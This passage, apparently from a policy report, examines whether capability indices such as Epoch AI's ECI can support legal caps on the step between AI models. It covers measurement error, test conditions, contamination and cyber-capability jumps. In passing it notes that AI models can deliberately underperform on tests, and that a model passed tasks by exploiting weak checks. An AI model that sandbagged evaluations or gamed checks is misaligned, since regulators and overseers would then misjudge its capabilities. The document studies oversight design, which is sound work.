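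Lewis calls the alternative account "far from conclusive", and the available scores are not enough to determine how much of the bend comes from the tests. They do show large gains in mathematics and programming. It is much less clear whether progress in other abilities sped up as much, as Epoch AI also cautions. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover fields where a computer can check the answer, which is also where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

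A better test would use a benchmark from another field, written before 2024, on which neither GPT-3.5 nor today's best models score near the floor or ceiling. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range. Running more old models on new tests would also help, at least for models that can answer some of the questions.

Suppose a legislature had set a cap in early 2024 at one year's normal progress, or about 8 points. By 2025, the leading models were gaining that much in under six months. If new tests caused part of this acceleration, the cap had become stricter relative to general capability even though the law hadn't changed. A tilt towards programming may still suit a legislature that worries mainly about AI speeding up AI research. But it should choose that tilt deliberately, because later benchmarks could otherwise tilt the index towards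 something else.

### METR's new tasks

METR has had to change its tests because models were outgrowing them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was measured at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that figure literally because the test set had few very long tasks, and METR had estimated the human completion time for many of those instead of measuring it.

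Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

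In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought much more work was needed.

Adding judgment tasks does not immediately balance an index. If every model scores zero on designing evaluations, that test cannot distinguish between them, and the other tests still determine the size of every step. Once some models begin to succeed, it may suddenly widen the gaps. The designs are also expensive to mark. METR's own staff had to assess them, and a regulator would need enough expert judges to be confident that a different panel would reach similar results.

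In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the ECI. If a cap counted only whether a model met the employee standard, there would be no step between any of the six, however far apart their ECI scores were.

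METR's update also includes METR's own index, the MCI, which has a separate modelling method. Since METR concentrates on abilities relevant to AI research, two models could easily be further apart on the MCI than on a broader index, or closer together. A law aimed at self-improvement might reasonably use such an index instead, with its own limit.

### Audits of faulty tasks

Auditing a benchmark for errors can change the measured size of a step as much as replacing the benchmark, and the result depends on which tasks the auditor examines. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, for example, concentrated on tasks that models often failed, which is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct answers but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones.

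Suppose a reference model passes 60 of 100 tasks and a new model passes 75, a step of 0.69 in log-odds. An auditor looks only at the new model's 25 failures and finds 10 faulty tasks, which the reference model also failed. Removing them raises the scores to 67% and 83%, and the step to 0.92.

Suppose the auditor also reviews the tasks that the new model passed. In 10 of them, the new model passed by exploiting a weak check without solving the problem, and the reference model failed. After the auditor removes these tasks as well, the scores are 75% and 81%, and the step shrinks to 0.37. A regulator should therefore have auditors review a random sample of all tasks, including those that both models passed, and apply any correction to both models before comparing them.

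### Frozen and revised test sets

A regulator could freeze the test set for as long as the law is in force. Every developer would know which tests count, and old results would stay comparable with new ones. But the set would saturate, probably within a few years, and developers would have time to train on similar tasks. Including very hard tests from the start would delay saturation. However, nobody can estimate a test's difficulty well until some model gets part of it right, and the designers would have to guess which skills will matter several model generations later.

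Revising the set keeps it informative but can change the distance between models that are already on the market. Two of Epoch AI's tables from 2025 give different ECI values for the same three OpenAI models:

| | One table | Another table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 137.4 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | 149.6 | 150.0 |
| Step from GPT-4.1 to o3 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Step from o3 to GPT-5 | 5.3 | 3.2 |

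New scores, new benchmarks or a different reasoning setting for one of the models could explain the changes. A cap of 5 points above o3 would prohibit GPT-5 based on the scores in the first table but allow it based on those in the second.

Linking the old and new versions can reduce this problem. The regulator would proceed roughly as follows:

1. While the old set still separates the best models, choose several existing models, including some near the frontier. Run them all on both sets under the same conditions.
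2. Estimate each model's ability on each set separately, and fit a line of the form new = a + b × old.
3. Use the line to convert the reference model's value, and multiply the cap by b. The constant a does not affect the cap.
4. Publish the conversion before any developer submits a model under the new version.

Suppose one model scores 150 on the old scale and 40 on the new one, and another scores 160 and 52. Then b is 1.2, and a cap of 5 points on the old scale becomes 6 on the new one. If the new benchmark set contains more coding, and the regulator had instead used two models that are unusually good at coding, they might also score 150 and 160 on the old scale but 42 and 58 on the new one. Then b would be 1.6, and the same cap would become 8 points.

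Both conversions are arithmetically correct, but the two benchmark sets measure different mixtures of skills, so no single conversion is right for every model. Using more models, with varied strengths, would at least expose the problem, because their results would scatter around the line. If the scatter is large compared with the cap, the regulator should admit that the new set is a new measure and openly choose a new limit.

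Another option is to replace only part of the set at a time, say a quarter, and use the remaining tests to connect the versions, much as shared benchmarks connect old and new models in the ECI. This takes less work but depends on the shared tests staying secret. If developers train on them, newer models will look more capable than they are. The fitting program will overestimate how difficult the replacement tests are, and so will also overestimate the ability of later models that do well on them.

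With either method, the link should use models close to those being judged under the law. The ECI fixes the values of two older models, which still allows the values of frontier models to change. A regulator would need to keep recent models available for testing, even after their developers had withdrawn them from sale.

A workable compromise would be to freeze each version of the index for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and run its successor alongside it for the last few months. The version in force when a developer submits a model would determine whether the step was legal, and later revisions would not change that result. The people who choose the next set of tests could still make the cap considerably stricter or looser, so a change of tests should go through the same public procedure as a change in the cap from 5 points to 6 or 8.

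## Measurement error, test conditions and incentives to score low

Even with a fixed curve and a frozen set of tests, every measurement would have some error. A cap of 5 points works only if a regulator can tell a 5-point step from a 2-point or 8-point one.

### The width of the published ranges

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 on the ECI, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. The record score was rising by about 15.5 points a year, so the range's width of 6.8 points equalled about five months of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI did not state the range's confidence level in its table of scores. The level is probably 90%, which Epoch AI used for the trend in the same analysis and for a later table of scores.

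The upper limit is 4.4 points above the estimate, but the lower limit is 2.5 points below it. A likely reason is that leading models score near the maximum on many tests, and a near-perfect score rules out a weak model more firmly than it rules out a very strong one.

Further results narrowed the range. With data from September 2026, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.06, with a 90% range of 151.28 to 155.05, just over half as wide as before. But a regulator would have to decide while the model was still new. In the same table, the strongest model listed, Claude Fable 5, which was released in June, had a range 6.4 points wide.

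A later estimate can also fall outside the earlier range. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 140.45 in the first table, where its 90% range ended at 142.15, and 142.99 in the second. Such a range should miss the true value about one time in ten, so a single case proves little. But the estimate moved by 2.5 points, half of a 5-point cap, even though the model had not changed.

The gaps between leading models are often smaller than this. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162.

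### The error of a difference

A step cap applies to the difference between two scores, and the error of a difference is not simply the sum of the two errors. Let σ_N and σ_R be the standard deviations of the errors in the new and reference models' scores, which measure how large those errors typically are. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Then

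σ_step = √(σ_N² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Nσ_R)

If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the half-widths of two 90% ranges combine in the same way. In the September table, GPT-5.5 scored 158.67, give or take about 2.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06, give or take about 2.9. The step between them is 2.4 points. Its 90% range depends heavily on the correlation, for which these are illustrative values:

| Correlation between the errors | 90% range for the step |
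|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 to 6.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 to 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 3.6 |

If the errors in the two models' scores are unrelated, the newer model might be weaker than the old one or more than 5 points ahead, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is clearly ahead and clearly within a 5-point cap. The two published ranges overlap in every case, so overlap alone does not show that two models are equally capable.

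Some errors affect both models alike and mostly cancel in the step between them. Suppose Epoch AI has the distance between its two anchor models slightly wrong, and the scale above GPT-5's score of 150 should be stretched by 10%. GPT-5.5 would rise by 0.9 points and Sol by 1.1, but the step between them would grow by only 0.2. An error in the difficulty of a test that both models took cancels in a similar way. The step is still affected by a lucky run by one model, unusual strength on one test, or a score on a test that the other model never took.

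With the Bayesian ECI that Barry helped to introduce, an auditor can subtract one model's score from the other's within each posterior draw, and so doesn't have to guess the correlation between the two scores.

If the reference model is the anchor, GPT-5, subtracting 150 from both ends of another model's range gives the range for the step without using the draws. Gemini 3 Pro was 4.0 points ahead of GPT-5 in the first table, with a range from 1.5 to 8.4, and 3.1 points ahead in the second, with a range from 1.3 to just over 5.

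Shared errors also matter on a single benchmark. Suppose the reference model solves 300 of 500 tasks and the new model solves 350, a gain of 10 points. If each model took its own random set of 500 tasks, the 90% range would be about 5 points either way. Now suppose both took the same 500, and the new model solved 70 that the reference model missed but missed 20 that it solved. The range would shrink to 3 points either way, because neither model got an easier set. To halve that range, a regulator would need about four times as many tasks.

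Those tasks also have to be independent. If a test's 100 questions are really 25 questions in four wordings each, counting them as 100 can make the range half as wide as it should be. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, deals with tests that have this kind of nested structure and are expensive to run on the most advanced models.

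Even a careful range covers only the errors that its statistical model includes. The ECI's ranges do not account for choices such as the cut-off for perfect scores, whose effect Tim H pointed out. They also cannot show that a developer tested its model badly.

### Who bears the error

A legislature that caps a step at 5 points has to decide what happens when the range for a step includes 5. It could use the best estimate, block a model only if the lower end of the range is above the cap, or permit a model only if the upper end is below the cap. Gemini 3 Pro's step over GPT-5 would pass under the first two rules. Under the third, it would fail clearly on the first table's figures and by 0.05 points on the second table's.

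Suppose the true step is known and the cap is 5 points. If the error in the measured step has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 90% of measurements will fall within 2.5 points of the true step.

| Rule | Chance of permitting a true step of 6 | Chance of blocking a true step of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate must be at most 5 | 25% | 25% |
| Block only if the lower end is above 5 | 84% | 1% |
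| Permit only if the upper end is below 5 | 1% | 84% |

With the best estimate, errors affect the developer and the public about equally. Under the lower-end rule, nearly all errors let models that are over the limit reach the public, while under the upper-end rule, nearly all of them force the developer to hold back models that comply.

The rules also give developers different incentives. If poor testing leaves an uncertainty of 5 points either way, the lower-end rule permits a model whose estimated step is 9.9, almost twice the cap, so a developer has good reason to run few tests. Under the upper-end rule, the same uncertainty would block a model with an estimated step of 0.1, so the developer would want to pay for better tests.

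That is a strong argument for the upper end, at least in a law that imposes a waiting period. A wrongly blocked model is delayed by 60 or 90 days, and the developer can use that time to narrow the range. The argument is weaker for an outright ban. It is also weaker if the best available tests leave a range wider than the cap, because then no improvement could pass.

The Bayesian draws also allow intermediate rules, which block a model when the probability of a breach exceeds a chosen threshold. A threshold of 50% is close to the best-estimate rule, and thresholds of 95% and 5% correspond to the lower-end and upper-end rules. A legislature could choose 20%, which would lean towards caution without requiring near-certainty that a model complies.

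### How test conditions move a score

The same model can get very different scores depending on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out its best performance. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond to reduce the effect of chance. In one case, the runs averaged 55%, with an error of 3 points, which disagreed with scores published elsewhere. Epoch AI suspects that the test settings differed, but says testers often don't report their prompt or temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. More runs cannot remove a difference caused by settings, because every run uses the same ones.

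Reasoning effort is one such setting. GPT-5 mini scores 141.96 with medium effort in one of Epoch AI's tables and 144.19 with high effort in the end-of-2025 table. The two scores come from different fits, so the extra effort may not explain the whole 2.2-point difference.

A model's score also depends on its tools and the software around it. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath on every model at maximum reasoning effort and with the same scaffold, the program that passes tasks and tools to the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This makes the comparison repeatable, though the scaffold may suit some models better than others. The ECI combines results from many testers, so its test conditions are less uniform. When Epoch AI published the ECI method, it listed infrastructure for like-for-like testing as future work.

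The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Whether that is useful depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone looking for a software flaw can test each candidate and keep the one that works, but someone who gets ten medical diagnoses may not know which one is right.

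A model can improve after it is tested. Suppose a developer measures a step of 4 points, receives permission and then fine-tunes the model, adding 2 more. The finished model is 6 points above the reference, although the developer never submitted a new model for inspection. A law would have to treat substantial fine-tuning as a new step or leave room for it in the original limit.

Better tools also raise the scores of old models. If a regulator compares a reference model's results from last year with a new model's results using this year's tools, part of the measured step comes from the tools. Both models need a new test under the same conditions.

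### Single answers and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test conditions can change the size of a step between models. The Google benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times and gave the models no tools.

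They then scored the same answers in several ways. The single-try score is the share of all answers that are right. For the strictest score, four of the model's six answers to each of a family's four questions are drawn at random, and the score is the chance that all 16 are right. The chance that all four answers drawn for a question are right is 1 if the model answered it correctly six times, 1/3 if five times and 1/15 if four times. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions.

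The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% under the strict rule. The drop would have been larger if failures were independent. For example, GPT-6 Astra was right on 96.8% of single tries, so with independent failures it would give 16 right answers in a row 59% of the time. It actually scored 83.4%, because its failures were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

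The step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra depends on both the scoring rule and the effort setting:

| Scoring rule and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single try, highest effort | 96.8% | 97.8% | +1.0 |
| All 16 right, highest effort | 83.4% | 92.4% | +9.0 |
| Single try, low effort | 96.1% | 94.9% | −1.2 |
| All 16 right, low effort | 80.9% | 74.3% | −6.6 |

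At the highest effort, the single-try gain is too small to distinguish from zero. The gain in consistency is clearer, even if the errors in the two models' scores are independent. At low effort, the newer model scores worse on both measures.

The amount of reasoning at "low effort" differs between the two models, however. At that setting, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 65 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per question, and GPT-6.2 Astra used 14. A regulator could therefore test both models at the same named setting and still compare different amounts of reasoning. Matching tokens would not fully solve this, because companies divide text into tokens differently and a token from a larger model takes more computing power. A limit on cost or computing power per task would be easier to defend, provided that testers try several limits.

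There is no standard way to correct scores for effort. Under the strict rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at its lowest and highest effort settings.

The figure a cap should use depends on the danger it addresses. If an attacker can make many attempts and recognize a success, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success within a realistic budget. For an AI agent that does research for days without supervision, consistency matters more, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The single-try score measures neither directly. A law covering both dangers would have to require that the step between models be calculated on each measure, and cap the larger step, or set separate limits if the two scales differ.

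Humanity's First Exam itself would be a poor basis for a cap. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that earlier models had failed, and most of the remaining errors involve vision. The benchmark is already saturated when measured by at least one right answer in a family, with all 18 models above 98%. But a regulator could apply the same scoring rules to tests of cyberattack or AI research. A model can keep becoming more consistent on hard tasks after it has learned to solve each of them occasionally, and a cap on the chance of occasional success would miss that improvement.

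### When developers gain from low scores

Developers normally want high scores because these attract customers and investors, so the usual worry is that published results overstate a model's capabilities. A step cap reverses the incentive for a developer near the limit, who gains from a low score for the new model or a high score for the reference model.

A developer could make the measured step look smaller without falsifying anything. It could test the new model at low effort, with few attempts and basic tools, and explain that thorough testing is expensive. Then it could spend months finding the best prompts and tools for the reference model. In the figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5, changing the effort level alone makes a difference of 32 points under the strict rule.

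Selective reporting can also make the measured step smaller. Suppose a developer runs the whole set of tests five times on each model, and the index varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer reports the new model's worst result and the reference model's best, the measured step shrinks by an average of 2.3 points. A true step of 6 would appear, on average, as 3.7. The law should require developers to register each run in advance and report every result.

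The law can create a milder version of this error if it names the highest-scoring existing model as the reference. If five models are equally capable, the one in first place is probably there partly by luck. With the same scatter, its score would be about 1.2 points too high on average, so a cap of 5 points would permit a true step of about 6.2.

Refusals can also lower a score. Humanity's First Exam counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time on these harmless questions. Counting its refusals as right answers would raise its strict score from 63.0% to about 67.4%. Refusals could be much more common on a test of dangerous skills, where a low score might reflect the safeguards instead of the model's ability. The developer can remove those safeguards for its own staff, so a cap on ability requires testing a version that doesn't refuse.

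A company that sells its model still has a commercial reason to show what the model can do, so a regulator can compare the scores the company advertises with those in its legal filing. If the advertised scores are higher, the filing is probably wrong. This check fails for a model that the company keeps for its own research, which is the use that Amodei's waiting period is meant to restrict.

AI models can deliberately underperform on tests, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.

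### Training on test material

A model trained on a benchmark's questions or answers may score above its real ability, a problem known as contamination. Under a step cap, the effect depends on which of the two models was trained on them.

Suppose a reference model could solve 50% of a test's tasks without having seen any answers, but scores 60% because some were in its training data. The new model was not trained on the answers and scores 70%. The measured step is 10 points instead of 20, or 0.44 in log-odds instead of 0.85. This can happen without cheating, because benchmark questions spread across the internet and developers train on much of it. If only the new model was trained on answers, the measured step is too large, which may delay a harmless model.

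A developer under a cap would want to remove test material from the new model's training data, which is good practice anyway, while leaving the reference model's inflated score alone. Contamination distorts the comparison less if it affects both models equally, but that can't be assumed. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If such a model served as the reference, the cap would probably be looser than it appeared. In Zhu's audit, removing suspect benchmarks changed the distances between models but hardly affected their order, so stable rankings don't show that the measured distances are reliable.

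### Private tests and outside testers

Private tests are the most direct remedy for contamination. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. The public questions rank models in almost the same order as the full set. A regulator could check for contamination by comparing each model's scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty. If the reference model scores 15 points higher on the public questions and the new model scores the same on both, the regulator should discard the public scores or at least give them little weight.

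Test questions are hard to keep private through repeated use. When a test runs on a developer's own servers, those servers receive every question. The regulator would need either a secure copy of the model or enforceable rules against keeping the questions, as well as a supply of replacement questions. Keeping questions private also doesn't fix weak elicitation.

Outside testers need more access than an ordinary customer has. They should be able to choose the reasoning effort and tools, read complete test records and work with a version of the model that does not refuse requests. They also need proof that they are testing the right weights, which the hashes in Wang's proposal would provide. The evaluators that Amodei wants to embed in companies could do this work if the law gave them the right to design their own tests, rather than only watch the developer's tests, which may be weak even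 when carried out correctly.

The regulator could let the developer and the outside testers each try to get the best score from both models, then use the higher valid score for each model. Testers would have to exclude results that came from leaked answers or broken marking. The two models would also need equal budgets, because taking the best of many attempts favors the model that got more attempts.

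A stronger test is to require fine-tuning, in which testers give both models the same short period of training on tasks similar to those in the test, without using the test questions, and then measure them again. Suppose the reference model rises from 40% to 45% and the new model from 44% to 62%. The new model's lead has grown from 4 points to 17. It may have had abilities that ordinary prompting did not bring out, or it may learn faster. This distinction matters less for a cap than for research, since anyone able to fine-tune the model could make the same improvement.

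A short fine-tuning run may fail to bring out an ability that a longer one would, so the test can still underestimate what the model can do. Long tasks are expensive to run even once, so testing every checkpoint this way would be impractical, especially if a developer could divide one advance into many small submissions. A regulator could begin with cheap tests on all checkpoints and require fine-tuning tests when the upper end of the range comes near the cap, or when a checkpoint scores much lower than its developer's forecasts implied.

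## Sharp gains in dangerous domains that a general index can miss

Even without measurement error, a general index can fail to show a dangerous gain. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computers and about the same at everything else, its index score will hardly change.

### How an index dilutes a jump in one field

An index like the ECI gives each model a single ability value, and a higher value raises the model's expected scores on all benchmarks. If a model improves in only one field, no single value fits all its scores well, so the fitted value falls between the one that would suit that field and the one that would suit the rest.

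For benchmark b, let p_b be the model's expected score and w_b = α_b × p_b(1 − p_b) the steepness of the score curve at that point. If the model's ability rises by Δ in one domain only, its scores there rise by about w_bΔ and its other scores stay where they were. If the program raises the single ability value by c, every expected score rises by about w_bc. A least-squares fit chooses the c that minimizes

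Σ_domain (w_bΔ − w_bc)² + Σ_others (w_bc)²

which gives

c = Δ × (Σ_domain w_b²)/(Σ_all w_b²)

The index therefore moves by Δ times the domain's share of the summed squared slopes, calculated at the model's current scores. If two of 50 equally informative benchmarks cover cyberattack, that share is 4%. If every benchmark also has a slope of 1, a gain of 3 log-odds units in cyberattack raises the index by 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 units.

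On the public ECI scale, a test slope of 0.15 lies between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A gain of 3 log-odds units on a test with that slope equals 20 ECI points. If the test has a 4% share in the index, the index rises by 0.8 points, which is far below a 5-point cap and well inside the published range of any frontier model.

The formula is an approximation for small changes, and 3 log-odds units is a large change. If all 50 tests have the same difficulty and the model starts at 50% on each, its scores on the two cyberattack tests rise to 95% and its average score rises to 51.8%. In the exact fit, the model's estimated ability then rises by 0.07 units instead of the 0.12 given by the formula, because the score curve flattens near the top.

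The domain's share also depends on the current scores. If the two cyberattack tests are already at 90% and the others are at 50%, each cyberattack test has about an eighth of the weight of any other test, and their combined share falls from 4% to about 0.5%.

In the Bayesian version of the ECI, a test's weight is roughly proportional to α_b² × p_b(1 − p_b)/σ_b², where σ_b is the test's estimated noise. A test with a score of 90% has about a third of the weight it would have at 50%. But if models often score far above or below what the index predicts on cyberattack tests, the program may estimate more noise for those tests and give them less weight, a quarter as much if the estimate doubles.

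In practice, the share is lower than in any of these examples. Epoch AI says the benchmarks behind the general ECI include "almost no" cybersecurity tests. It also warns in its FAQ that highly specialized models may receive low ECI scores even if they are very capable in their own field.

The jump is still visible in the residuals (each test's actual score minus the score the index predicts), but a rule that uses only the index discards them. In the 50-test example, the index predicts 52% on the cyberattack tests and the model scores 95%, a residual of 43 points.

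### Evidence that abilities rise together

Dilution matters only if abilities can move separately, and most studies of benchmark scores have found that abilities largely move together. People show a similar pattern. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this pattern by finding the single weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In human test batteries, this combination, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

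The share is higher for AI models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90%, though only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

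*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors rather than one: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at only 0.43 and 0.51.

If this pattern extends to dangerous skills, a general index is a reasonable warning system. A model that is much better at hacking will usually be better at programming and long tasks too, so the index will rise. A general index also uses many more tests than an index for any one field, so its errors are smaller, and a developer cannot easily hold a model's score down by neglecting one skill.

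But a high share of explained variation is weaker support for a step cap than it seems. These studies include models from several years, and the new ones are much better than the old ones at nearly everything, which Krakauer points out inflates the correlations. A cap compares two models released perhaps four months apart, whose general abilities differ much less.

Suppose that general ability has a standard deviation of 12 ECI points across all the models in a table, and that cyberattack ability, put on the same scale, correlates with it at 0.9. The general score then explains 81% of the variation in cyberattack ability, and the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 12 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 5 points. So even with this strong correlation, a model's cyberattack ability would typically differ from what its general score implies by roughly the size of a 5-point cap.

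The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The decline at the end coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which improved more in mathematics than in general knowledge. However, four models are far too few to establish a decline. With only four, the first factor must account for at least a third of the variation, and by chance it would often account for more than half. Krakauer acknowledges this limitation.

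Around the start of September 2026, outside researchers published a four-axis version of the ECI, the most recent attempt to separate abilities. Its axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. A benchmark can draw on all four, and a model's strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. When the researchers left out some scores and predicted them from the rest, four axes were much more accurate than one, and the difference was about 30 times its uncertainty. Some of this advantage probably comes from the human results in the same table, which a single axis fits especially badly.

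The axes are not firmly established either. The table of scores is so sparse that the analysis requires extra assumptions, and even with them, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently on the agentic axis.

For a safety law, a bigger problem is that no axis separately measures a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The tests that best define the science axis mix questions on hazardous biology and chemistry with ordinary graduate science and research mathematics. A regulator who capped gains on that axis could not tell whether a model had improved at virology or at algebra. Four axes dilute a sharp gain less than a single index does, but they follow the main patterns in the scores, which may not match the dangers the law is meant to address.

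### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of its July model Kimi K3. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, because people who download an open-weight model can use it without supervision. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5%.

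General measures rose much less. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 44 for K3 on the same scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a smaller gain on an internal test of long programming tasks.

| Measure | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws, without the removal | 33.3% | 90.5% | 2.95 |
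| Exploiting software flaws, released version | 33.3% | 81% | 2.14 |
| Artificial Analysis index, treated as a percentage | 44 | 55 | 0.44 |
| Long programming tasks | 55.95% | 61.2% | 0.22 |

By this count, the released model's gain in hacking was about five times its gain on the general index and ten times its gain in long programming tasks. The comparison is rough because the index includes converted Elo ratings and each test has its own slope. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests in that version of the index, and none is specifically about cyberattacks.

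A 5-point cap on this index would still have stopped K3.1 Pro, which made a large general gain of 11 points. But the index would have been almost useless for judging the effect of Moonshot's filtering of the training data. The unfiltered version failed half as many hacking tasks as the released one, and none of the index's tests would directly show that difference.

The removal also gives some support to the idea of a general factor, because it took away only about a quarter of the gain in log-odds. The rest presumably came from K3.1 Pro's broader improvement at programming and using tools, which no filter on hacking material would remove.

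Part of the jump was K3.1 Pro catching up with other models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. On Moonshot's own test, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, above the released K3.1 Pro. K3 may therefore have been unusually weak at hacking for its general ability, and K3.1 Pro closer to normal. That explanation does little to ease concern about attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the model matched Anthropic's strong June model on three simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

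### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a domain index, the Cyber ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI counted both models' advances among the largest in cyber capability since it began testing.

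GPT-5.5's general score shows no such lead. In Epoch AI's September table, it was 5.6 points above Gemini 3 Pro, which was released about five months before GPT-5.5. At the usual 15.5 points a year, five months should bring about 6.5 points. So GPT-5.5 was ahead of the trend in cyberattack but roughly on it in general ability, although errors in the two general scores could hide a lead of a month or two.

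The same comparison is harder for Mythos Preview. An early internal checkpoint of the model has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, so a cap written in general index points could not have been applied to it. A lead of 7 months on cyber tests also does not prove that the model was further ahead in hacking than in other skills, since a model well ahead in every field would also lead on cyber tests.

The early checkpoint was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, while the April version was much better. Some observers who doubted that Mythos Preview was special had seen results from the early checkpoint. Several of the tests then in use were also nearly saturated, and the gap became clear only with newer ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A developer that tested the early checkpoint and assumed the rest of the family was similar would have missed most of the advance.

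A cyberattack takes more than one skill, because the attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but was less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's partners were also spending much more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The Cyber ECI mostly measures exploits, so it could miss a jump in finding flaws, just as a general index can miss a jump in hacking.

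### Biology

The public numbers for biology describe what models know more than what they can help someone do. The four-axis researchers compiled scores on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to what weapons work requires, and on GPQA Diamond, which covers ordinary graduate science:

| Test | Human experts | Best AI model | Model's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
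| WMDP Biology | 60.5% | 87.5% | 1.52 |
| WMDP Chemistry | 43.3% | 80.9% | 1.71 |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 94.6% | 1.40 |

The models lead experts by similar margins on all three, as a strong general factor would produce. These margins don't measure the step from one model to the next, and because the GPQA score is so high, faulty questions could change that figure considerably. Still, none of the three shows anything like the uneven jumps in cyberattack capability.

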